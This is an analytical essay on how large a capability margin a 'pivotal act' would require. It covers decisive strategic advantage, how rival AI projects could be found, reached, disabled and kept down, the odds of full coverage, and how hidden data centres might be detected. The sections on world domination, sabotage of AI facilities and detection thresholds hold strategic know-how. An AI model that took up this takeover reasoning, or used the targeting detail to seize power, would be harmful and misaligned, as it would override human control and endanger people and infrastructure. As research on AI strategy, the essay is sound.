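# How Large a Capability Margin a Pivotal Act Would Need

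## Pivotal acts and the capability margin

A pivotal act is a single action by a single actor that decisively improves humanity's odds of surviving advanced artificial intelligence. In the usual example, a developer uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend without doing anything harmful. It is associated mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the people around them.

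The case for a pivotal act rests on two premises. The first is that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at practically every kind of thinking, would by default pursue goals nobody wanted and would probably kill everyone in the process. The second is that many companies and states will be able to build one. If both are true, then even after a careful developer builds a safe system, another laboratory a few months or years behind can still build an unsafe one. People who accept both premises tend to conclude that somebody must prevent this and will need a powerful AI to help. They agree much less on how powerful that AI must be, or how far ahead of everyone else's it must be.

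### A guarded definition

Yudkowsky published his definition in 2015 on Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. Arbital's makers abandoned it in 2017, and according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later moved its public pages there. For years hardly anyone used the term. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020, and much more after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon suspected that most of these people had learned the term from context and never read the definition.

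Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon is meant to exclude anything whose effects a later catastrophe would wipe out. A cure for cancer would help many people, but if a hostile superintelligence arrives ten years later, the cure won't change the long-term outcome.

The difference also has to be large, and Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to explain how large. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and dealing continues until an ace or some other game-ending card turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal either.

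Yudkowsky calls the definition "guarded", by which he means that people will be strongly tempted to stretch it and should not. Someone whose project matters less than they had hoped will look for a longer chain of reasoning by which it still counts. In one of the Arbital examples, a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link held, the paper would be one small input among thousands into international goodwill, and the guarded definition is meant to exclude effects that run through such a large common pool.

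The candidates that pass are drastic. One is enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. Another is a limited, task-specific AI that turns human researchers into fast-running software or prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Yudkowsky adds that, in the good case, this prevention is only temporary and its collateral damage is acceptable. Making a billion dollars on the stock market fails the test, as does an expensive and unreliable method of adding five IQ points. Yudkowsky considers two cases borderline: a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

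The list of failures also includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it is 17 million lines long. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Yudkowsky's classification has held up so far. Although the proof is strong evidence of what such a system can do, it left every rival developer as free as before to build the next one.

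Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that settled the long-run future, including an AI exterminating humanity. Alignment researchers kept finding that they had no precise term for the good events alone, so the Arbital page now uses "pivotal act" for good events, "existential catastrophe" for bad ones and "astronomically significant event" for both. The old usage matters when estimating how capable an actor must be, because wrecking the world looks much easier than securing it, and an older text on "pivotal" capabilities may be referring to either.

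People have since also stretched the term to cover anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) by a few years or decades. Raemon objected to this. One commenter under the post accepted that a delay can qualify if a second plan turns the extra time into lasting safety, so if that plan needs six years, an act that delays AGI by six years is enough. The commenter preferred acts that hold for as long as necessary, because forecasts that something very novel will be ready within a set number of years so often fail. On this view, an actor has to be strong enough to keep its rivals stopped for years, which may be much harder than stopping them once.

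In conversation, people usually use "pivotal act" in an even narrower sense. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, described it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) as the plan that a team with a safe AGI should forcibly, even if nonviolently, shut down all other AGI projects. The standard example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the chips that AI models run on. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch instead proposes reaching a similar result through many acts by many people and institutions.

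Another commenter on Raemon's post wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions. This objection has some force when applied to capability thresholds, since even a sharply defined category of acts may not become possible at a sharply defined level of capability.

The capability threshold matters because capability is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky sees the central problem of limited AI as finding a pivotal act narrow enough that a system confined to it would be far less dangerous to build. It is easy to find a perfectly safe AI that is useless for this purpose, such as his examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but hard to find the least capable system that could perform a pivotal act.

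### Decisive strategic advantage

The other main term in this discussion, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, that would let the project or AI holding it "achieve complete world domination". Writers who favour an AI race between states tend to avoid the phrase. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points to a milder term, "robust military superiority", in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

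A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, whereas a pivotal act is something an actor does. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo stresses in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that an actor with the advantage might not use it successfully. It might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over, or might try and fail through bad luck. People in charge may well be cautious, since few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain human holders of the advantage would not restrain an artificial system. An actor that did use it could create a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

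An actor that could dominate the world but leaves it alone has performed no pivotal act, and one that uses its power to install a permanent tyranny has caused a catastrophe instead. Some acts on Yudkowsky's list also seem to need much less than the ability to dominate the world. A country that learned to raise its scientists' intelligence far beyond the natural maximum might transform humanity's prospects without being able to defeat anybody. Shutting down every rival AI project would take more, because some of those projects belong to nuclear-armed states or operate under their protection. An actor able to overrule all of them at once is at least close to having a decisive strategic advantage.

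How much power that takes depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might be worth little today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because whoever dominates perhaps has to be safe from every present and future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for the lesser level of power, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI could have a major strategic advantage and still be unable to protect anyone from the next AI.

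### Five quantities and two opponents

An actor can be ahead in several ways that do not substitute freely for one another, so from here on "capability margin" means a set of five quantities. The first three roughly follow the distinction in Bostrom's book between superintelligence of quality, speed and numbers.

| Quantity | What it measures | Against humanity as a whole | Against the nearest rival developer |
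|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | How good the thinking is, regardless of how long it takes | Can the AI find ideas that the best human experts would miss even with ample time? | Can it find ideas that the rival's AI would miss? |
| Speed | How much thinking fits into an hour | AI time against human time | One AI's pace against the other's |
| Number of copies | How many minds work at once | Copies against the world's skilled workers | Copies against the rival's copies |
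| Physical resources | Chips, energy, factories, robots, weapons, money | The actor's share of the world's total | The actor's stock against the rival's |
| Time lead | How long the opponent would need to get where the actor is now | Years that people without such AI would need | Months or days until the rival catches up |

The quantities can combine in very different proportions. Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers, fifty people running at 10,000 times normal speed, would have an enormous margin in speed and none in quality. Quality is also hard to infer from results. A machine's 17-million-line proof may reflect both insight and a volume of work that no human team would have had the patience for.

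Time lead differs in kind from the other four because it describes how long one actor would need to catch up with another, not how strong either of them is. Suppose the leader's level in some ability at time *t* is *L*(*t*) and the rival's is *R*(*t*). The gap is *L*(*t*) − *R*(*t*), or the ratio of the two if ratios suit the ability better. The time lead is the *τ* for which *R*(*t* + *τ*) = *L*(*t*). The pace of progress determines how large a gap a given time lead produces. If an ability grows by 10% a year for both sides, a six-month lead makes the leader about 5% better. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as good. Kokotajlo similarly separates a lead in time from a lead in ideas. A project with 100 secret discoveries is 90 ideas ahead of a project with 10, but its time lead is however long the second project needs to reach 100. One lead can grow while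 the other shrinks.

The choice of opponent can change the answer completely, as a case from November 2026 shows. Since the late 1970s computer scientists had tried to prove that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from an *n* by *n* grid of entries. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of *n*, and the conjecture holds that for the permanent it grows faster than any such power. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and its competitor OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic showed that the permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's bound of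 exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> *n*)). The releases came about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, and the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

Both companies were more than four decades of failed attempts ahead of mathematicians without such tools, while the gap between the two companies was something like an afternoon. Release times are only a rough guide, since either company could have held its result back for a while, and theorem-proving is one ability among many. Still, the first margin is tens of thousands of times as large as the second.

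The same pattern has appeared in cryptography, which has more obvious strategic uses. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there for human cryptographers to find. Neither company could treat the discovery as a private advantage, because the other had it too. A margin of this sort lasts only until opponents react, and both companies have told the US government and are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

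For a pivotal act in the narrower sense, even a vast margin over unaided humans may not be enough. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that, between the United States and China, reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically bring supremacy, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always stays nearly as good. Sceptics of Bostrom's scenario go further. As Kokotajlo paraphrases them in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, they expect that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will form to balance any advantage it has. If they are right, no actor will ever have much of a margin over its nearest rival, however capable AI becomes.

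### The intelligence ceiling

Machines may also stop becoming cleverer. An intelligence ceiling is a level beyond which more cognitive ability is unattainable or adds little power in the world. In the first case, minds much better than the best human minds cannot exist or cannot be built. In the second, they can, but the extra cleverness runs into obstacles that thinking does not remove: experiments take time, factories take years to build, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. The ceiling may differ between fields. The recent proofs show that in mathematics it is higher than what people had managed by themselves, but they leave open how much a better mind would gain in war, persuasion or engineering.

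A ceiling would limit the five quantities unequally. It would cap quality for everybody, so a later rival would eventually match the leader in quality, but speed, copies and physical resources could keep growing. A low ceiling would therefore rule out a pivotal act if the act required a much better mind, but it would matter much less if a million tireless experts were enough.

The question is then how much of each quantity an actor would need for a given pivotal act, relative to humanity and to its nearest rival, and how long it would need to keep that margin.

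## The steps in disabling rival AI projects

Yudkowsky's usual measure of how much power a pivotal act takes is "burn all GPUs". In his example, a swarm of microscopic machines finds and melts AI chips across the whole Earth. He calls this "a mild overestimate" of what an actor would have to do to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later, and he doesn't propose doing it. If it were not an overestimate, he reasons, it would be the easiest pivotal act available, and he could no longer deny advocating it. He thinks easier acts exist because it would be needlessly hard to align machines that roam an open environment full of people and infrastructure they must not harm.

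Yudkowsky wants an example he can disown because every pivotal act he knows of is far outside what people will seriously discuss in politics. But he doesn't describe "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see", so nobody else can check how mild the overestimate is.

Yudkowsky counts melting the chips as a pivotal act if the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, so that AGI development stops until somebody decides to unlock it. "A brief spasmodic costly delay" does not count. He expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and weaker and weaker ones after that, because chips spread and methods improve. A short delay would only postpone this. A pivotal act has to "upset the current gameboard", in Arbital's phrase, but after a short delay the same actors would resume their work, now with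 a reason to hide their computers.

An actor attempting such an act has to find every rival project, reach it, disable it, survive the response and keep it disabled. These five steps differ a lot in what limits them, which is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky's swarm would do nearly all of this with one technology.

### What limits each step

Finding a project takes evidence as well as intelligence. A better mind can get more out of satellite images or electricity records, but somebody has to collect them first. Many large sites are publicly known. By September 2026, *AI data centers*, a public database kept by the research group Epoch AI, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. More than half was therefore outside the database, and a dangerous project need not belong to a famous company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)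 tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Developers may also learn to spread their work over many small sites or put it underground, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a critique of the idea that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

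To reach a project, the actor needs some way to affect it. Critch lists four kinds of forcible shutdown: hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, generating media campaigns that get them closed by legal means, and threatening them until they close. The actor's access determines which of these it can use. A media campaign that could close a company in California would do little to a project run by the Chinese government, and even the best hacker needs a way into a network that is cut off from the internet. An attacker that has access may not need to be especially clever. Iran needed no lead in AI to damage three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East with drones on 1 March 2026, an attack that *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) recounts.

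Deciding what to disable is harder, because a project consists of chips, data, trained models, methods and people who know how to use them. Its owner can restore data from backups, take spare chips out of storage or move a training run to another building. If every GPU disappeared, ordinary processors could still do some of the same work. Commenters discussing Yudkowsky's example noted that the actor can slow AI further by destroying more kinds of computer, but this does more damage to an economy that runs on them. A selective attack also needs a reliable way to tell forbidden machines from permitted ones, and chip designers would try to get around it. Thinking ability matters a great deal if the act depends on an invention such as Yudkowsky's swarm, but less if the actor only needs explosives and access to a known building.

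The response could come from the rivals, from governments that protect them or from the actor's own government. It could be severe even if the attack used only software. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Good judgement may help an actor foresee a response or talk an opponent out of it. If that fails, the actor's survival depends on physical defences and on whether enough people still obey its orders.

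Time limits the last step more than any other, because rivals can rebuild, and at present they could do so quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of computing power). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of new computing capacity at nine months. On these figures, if every AI chip in the world had been destroyed at the end of 2025 and the factories left running, new production would have replaced them all in about eight months. A lasting act must therefore also stop the factories, or intercept what they make, until the danger has passed. During that time, researchers can also look for ways to do more with fewer chips.

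No one can take back a trained model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Suppose an actor shut down its rivals by hacking them, and its own AI then stopped improving. If the gap stayed the same and others could keep training models, anyone could download an equally skilled AI about half a year later and use it to find and fix the weaknesses the actor had exploited.

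### Coverage

Coverage is the share of rival projects that an act finds and stops. It has to be nearly complete, since one missed project may build the dangerous AI. If the actor stops each of *n* projects independently with probability *p*, the chance of stopping them all is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 projects and a 95% chance of stopping each, that is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, and on average one project survives.

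| Number of rival projects | Chance of stopping all, at 95% each | Chance of stopping all, at 99% each | Chance needed against each for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 99.9% |

The number of projects matters as much as the actor's skill, and it tends to rise as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. To stop any one project, the actor has to find it, reach it and disable it. If these steps are equally hard, each must succeed about 99.8% of the time to give the actor a 99.5% chance of stopping a given project out of 20. Few human efforts against a determined opponent come close to that success rate. Stuxnet, the software that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed perhaps a tenth of them.

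If a missed project is still years from a dangerous AI, the actor can try again. If each of two independent attempts had a 95% chance of stopping any given project, only one project in 400 would survive both, and the chance of stopping all 20 would rise to 95%. But the attempts would hardly be independent, because the projects that survived the first would be the best hidden or best defended, and would now know that somebody was trying to disable them.

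The assumption of independence can also fail in the actor's favour. Suppose all 20 projects rely on the same vulnerable component, so that an attack on it stops either all of them or none. If the attack has a 95% chance of success, the actor has a 95% chance of stopping every project, instead of 36%. The average number of survivors is still one, but it now reflects a 5% chance that all 20 survive, whereas under independence one or two would probably survive. However strong the dependence, the chance of stopping every project can't be higher than the chance of stopping the hardest one.

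Chips are the most promising shared component. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chip wafers, according to Epoch AI. An actor that controlled its factories could cut off future supplies to most projects without knowing where those projects were. This would greatly help to keep rivals disabled, but it wouldn't affect the chips they already had. Some projects also have other suppliers. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, although Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

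A few such exceptions can undo most of the benefit. Suppose 18 of 20 projects depend on one supplier, so that the actor has a 95% chance of stopping them together, while the other two have their own supplies and the actor has a 50% chance of stopping each. The chance of stopping all 20 is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 24%. Perfect control over the shared supplier would raise it only to 25%, but a 90% chance of stopping each of the other two would raise it to 77%. An actor preparing to stop every project should therefore worry most about the projects that least resemble the others, which are likely to include those of rival states.

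Warnings also make failures correlated, which hurts the actor, because once the first project is disabled, the rest can disconnect, disperse or ask their governments for protection. The actor therefore has to strike every project at nearly the same time. That requires many copies or weapons in place at once, and a single mind can't substitute for them, even a very brilliant one.

### Design time and building time

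In a comment on Critch's post, an engineer of combined hardware and software systems argues that people who debate pivotal acts overrate intelligence and underrate resources and time. The engineer estimated that coming up with a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort in past projects. Nearly all the rest went into building a version, finding out why it failed, changing the design and building another. On this view, people who expect an AI to produce GPU-melting machines soon after thinking of them overlook how long this development takes.

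The engineer said the AI would have to design the machines' power supplies, sensors, processors and software, then the equipment to make them, and quite possibly the equipment to make that equipment. Bulk orders of ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and during the shortage some took a year. A fully equipped factory needs about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. Hacking somebody else's factory would not avoid these delays, because no factory runs entirely without people and even a highly automated one needs physical changes before it can make something new. Biological methods also have delays. Pfizer aimed to cut the time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8, with the whole production line already in place.

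Perfect foresight would not remove every delay. Contractors can make wiring mistakes even when the design is flawless, and when known physics allows several answers, only an experiment can show which is right. The effort would cost billions of dollars and employ many people, some of whom would tell outsiders about it.

If thinking takes up only 1% of a 100-week project, even an infinitely fast designer would still need 99 weeks. Better thinking can save more, because a designer who is better at working out why a prototype failed should have fewer failures. Suppose human engineers would get a machine right on the sixth attempt, with a 15-week wait for parts each time. They would spend 90 weeks waiting. An AI that needed two attempts would wait 30 weeks, and one that succeeded on the first would wait 15. Speed alone would save none of this waiting. Even 15 weeks could be too long, because the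 actor's lead may be only a few months.

Another participant replied that the right comparison is with life, which already assembles complicated machinery from simple, abundant ingredients, so a self-replicating machine would need no long supply chain. The engineer agreed that everything else could follow from the first such machine, but thought that making it would require a series of new tools, each built with the earlier ones. The engineer accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but doubted that it could skip this preparation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many tools are missing between existing laboratories and the first self-replicating machine. Nobody knows the number, and a very capable AI might find a shorter route than any human engineer can see.

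The objection is much weaker against acts that use what already exists. Of the four kinds of shutdown on Critch's list, only the robots clearly need a new industry. Hacking and media campaigns can run on computers the actor already has, and a threat may need only a convincing demonstration of either. Most of the work in these acts is design, so a large margin in thinking could help a lot.

The acts that look easiest to carry out quickly are mostly poor at keeping rivals disabled. An attack on data can leave the chips and offline backups intact. A media campaign cannot close a project that answers to a foreign government. A threat works only if its targets believe it and cannot strike first, and the engineer doubted that states would give in to a company in any case. Physical attacks with existing weapons destroy hardware, but the owners can replace it as long as the factories run. A great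 power might prevent that by occupying the factories, which requires no invention. Its margin would then lie in its armed forces and its willingness to risk a war. Yudkowsky's swarm would be the best at keeping rivals disabled, but it needs hardware that does not exist.

A much better mind might find an act that escapes this trade-off. Yudkowsky thinks some act is easier than his example, though he denies that any AI weak enough to be safe could perform one. The engineer's argument still means that anyone who claims an act could be over in days must explain what the AI would build it from.

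### Seizure by the home state

Everything so far assumes that the actor keeps control of its own AI. In a discussion of the GPU example, a questioner asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team. Without such backing, the questioner expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AI and use it for other purposes.

Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt GPU farms all over the world could probably melt other things, or credibly threaten to, so a government might be unable to seize anything. But he conceded that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if alignment were solved. He did not expect that the owners of the big AI laboratories, or the governments they answer to, would knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. Even so, he thought the alignment problem was much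 harder than the political one. He found it "a lot easier" to imagine Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, forming a closed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would safely align the AI that carries out the act.

The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough. Larger states would be tempted to take the AI and its team, and a small country that had just destroyed vast amounts of other people's property would face great legal and diplomatic pressure. Another participant thought Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects.

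That protection exists only once the weapon works. Until then the project is an ordinary company, so the police can arrest its staff and the state can cut off its electricity. It is vulnerable throughout the months of building that the engineer described, and a factory full of unfamiliar machinery is hard to explain. An act that runs on existing computers is easier to prepare in secret, but it may leave the team with no means of defending itself when the police arrive.

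Government support removes much of this problem. Another commenter under Critch's post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned, godlike AI in a basement would need no political ability, and somebody who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Any realistic actor needs some of both. A state can supply legal cover, intelligence, weapons and factories, all of which reduce the margin in thinking that an act requires. But a developer that gains the state's protection may lose control over what the AI does, and foreign governments will treat whatever follows as an attack by that state.

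### Internal time pressure

Even an actor that completes all five steps may gain little time. Cederborg argues this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, using a scenario that is highly favorable to the actor. A group of people has been enhancing its own intelligence, giving each new version of the method to only a quarter of the members as a precaution. The group builds a limited AI that turns its members into software, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from every competing project. This gives them unlimited time to design a second AI, a "sovereign" that will act on the world according to whatever goal they give it. A majority vote can launch the sovereign or strip members of their votes.

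The most recently enhanced members then discover that the latest version of the method has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and vote them out of power. Since waiting would lose them their say over how the sovereign will work, they have a reason to persuade the others to launch it now, despite the risk that its goal has a flaw nobody has noticed. They may well succeed, since they are the most capable members of the group and probably the most persuasive. The time pressure that used to come from outside rivals now comes from within the group.

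The same thing can happen without secrets or enhanced minds. In a second example, an electorate controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a sovereign. One side has the votes to launch one with its preferred goal, but ordinary political change is slowly shrinking its majority, so it has a reason to launch before its share falls below two-thirds.

Haste would be dangerous because flaws in a proposed goal can be hard to spot. Cederborg's example comes from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. One version settles disagreements through a kind of parliament, which gives a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The proposal was fairly prominent, yet nobody noticed this flaw for years. A group able to carry out the act might still miss such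 a flaw, because skill at building an AI that pursues a given goal need not come with skill at judging the goal.

These scenarios show that internal pressure is possible, but not how likely it is, and both depend on voting rules that allow an early launch. A compulsory waiting period of a century would remove the incentive in both cases if nobody could repeal it. The founders would have to agree on the rule before they knew who stood to lose from it, and the limited AI would have to enforce it against them. Otherwise, the actor's own members could still race one another, even with a margin large enough to stop every outside rival.

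In the essay's original title, Cederborg said that a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time. One reader objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another pointed to Arbital's example of uploading researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers may still fail to solve alignment. On that reading, an act can greatly improve humanity's odds and still leave the people who performed it very little time for the work meant to follow.

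## Finding every rival AI project

An actor looking for rival projects is unlikely to miss the biggest ones. A developer that wants to train a leading model has to buy thousands of chips, supply them with megawatts of electricity, cool them, put up buildings and hire researchers whose careers are largely public. An outsider can look for traces of each, and many appear months before the model exists.

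### Signs of a large project

A search for rival AI projects would start with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Anyone with the sales records of a few such firms could see where most new chips first went. Data centres also contain many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests using documents from the suppliers of those components to look for hidden sites.

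Electricity use can also reveal an AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A load that large stands out on a power grid, though a state could keep it off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

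Heat is harder to hide, because the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry updated on 6 November 2026, illustrates how much an outsider can work out from this equipment. Epoch AI combined satellite images, a model that infers power use from cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of Huawei's chips. It estimated that the site in Inner Mongolia held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, had 170 megawatts for its computers and had cost $6.4 billion. It expects the site to hold the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI could also tell which buildings were running. Its *Satellite Explorer* points to coloured smears on some of Building 5's cooling fans in an August 2026 image, a sign that the fans were spinning.

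These figures work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for Nvidia's H100s. Huawei's chips use more power for the same computing, so they make a Chinese site easier to spot.

Local permits also help find projects. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* recounts that xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 in Memphis across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI uses turbine permits as one of its sources. Researchers are another source, since they change jobs, complain and sometimes talk to foreign intelligence services. Network traffic reveals a service with millions of users, but a training run inside one building needs little contact with the outside. A developer that publishes a model reveals its own existence and how good the model is, but not where its computers are.

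So far, researchers have mostly used these methods on companies that were not hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier version of Epoch AI's database that covered only 15% of the world's AI chips. By September 2026, the database covered 44% of computing power. A small team found the additional capacity without spies or subpoenas, which suggests that a good part of what is still missing is unlisted rather than hidden.

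### How small a site can be and still show up

The best published figure for the smallest data centre these methods can detect is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. It comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Cooling explains the drop. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.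 The container uses about 100 kilowatts, similar to a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

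They rate each method by the size of site it can find and do not estimate how long the search would take. Estimates of the chance of success are easier to find in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) draws on International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that put the probability of detecting a covert nuclear weapons effort at about 90%. It also counts four clear clandestine programmes that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but this count leaves out any that stayed secret. The 90% figure is probably optimistic for AI, partly because nuclear work leaves radioactive material behind and computing does not.

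Even a 90% chance of finding each hidden project would give an actor only a 12% chance of finding all 20, and a short deadline makes this worse. Suppose the 90% applies to a five-year search with the same chance of discovery each year. Each project would then have a 37% chance of being found in the first year and only a 21% chance in the first six months. A treaty organisation could keep looking, but an actor whose lead over its rivals lasts six months would have to strike with most of the hidden projects still unknown.

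Most of the research on detection also assumes help that a lone actor would not have. Satellites work without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace and power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues (2025) judge that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme requires special hardware inside the data centres, and an actor planning to attack them is unlikely to get that access. Such an actor might benefit from surprise, however, because a company that expects no attack has little reason to disguise its cooling towers, whereas under a treaty, potential violators would know what to conceal.

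### Smuggled chips, rented computers and copied models

Chip sales are a good guide only if the chips stay with the buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it is wide largely because the amount of undetected smuggling is unknown.

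Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected the total for false allegations and unnoticed cases. In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. Second, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume per dealer. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, which is reassuringly close given how rough both methods are.

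To correct for unnoticed cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the chip smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. This is a judgement by analogy, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It includes smuggling detected at any time, often well after the chips had moved.

A project that uses smuggled chips can still be visible, because the chips need power and cooling, and many probably run ordinary commercial services in data centres that anyone can photograph. But smuggling does hide who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, and they treat the remainder, on the order of a million chips, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden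 cluster. That bound is too loose to rule out a serious rival, because a million H100s could train a model like most of Anthropic's in about three days.

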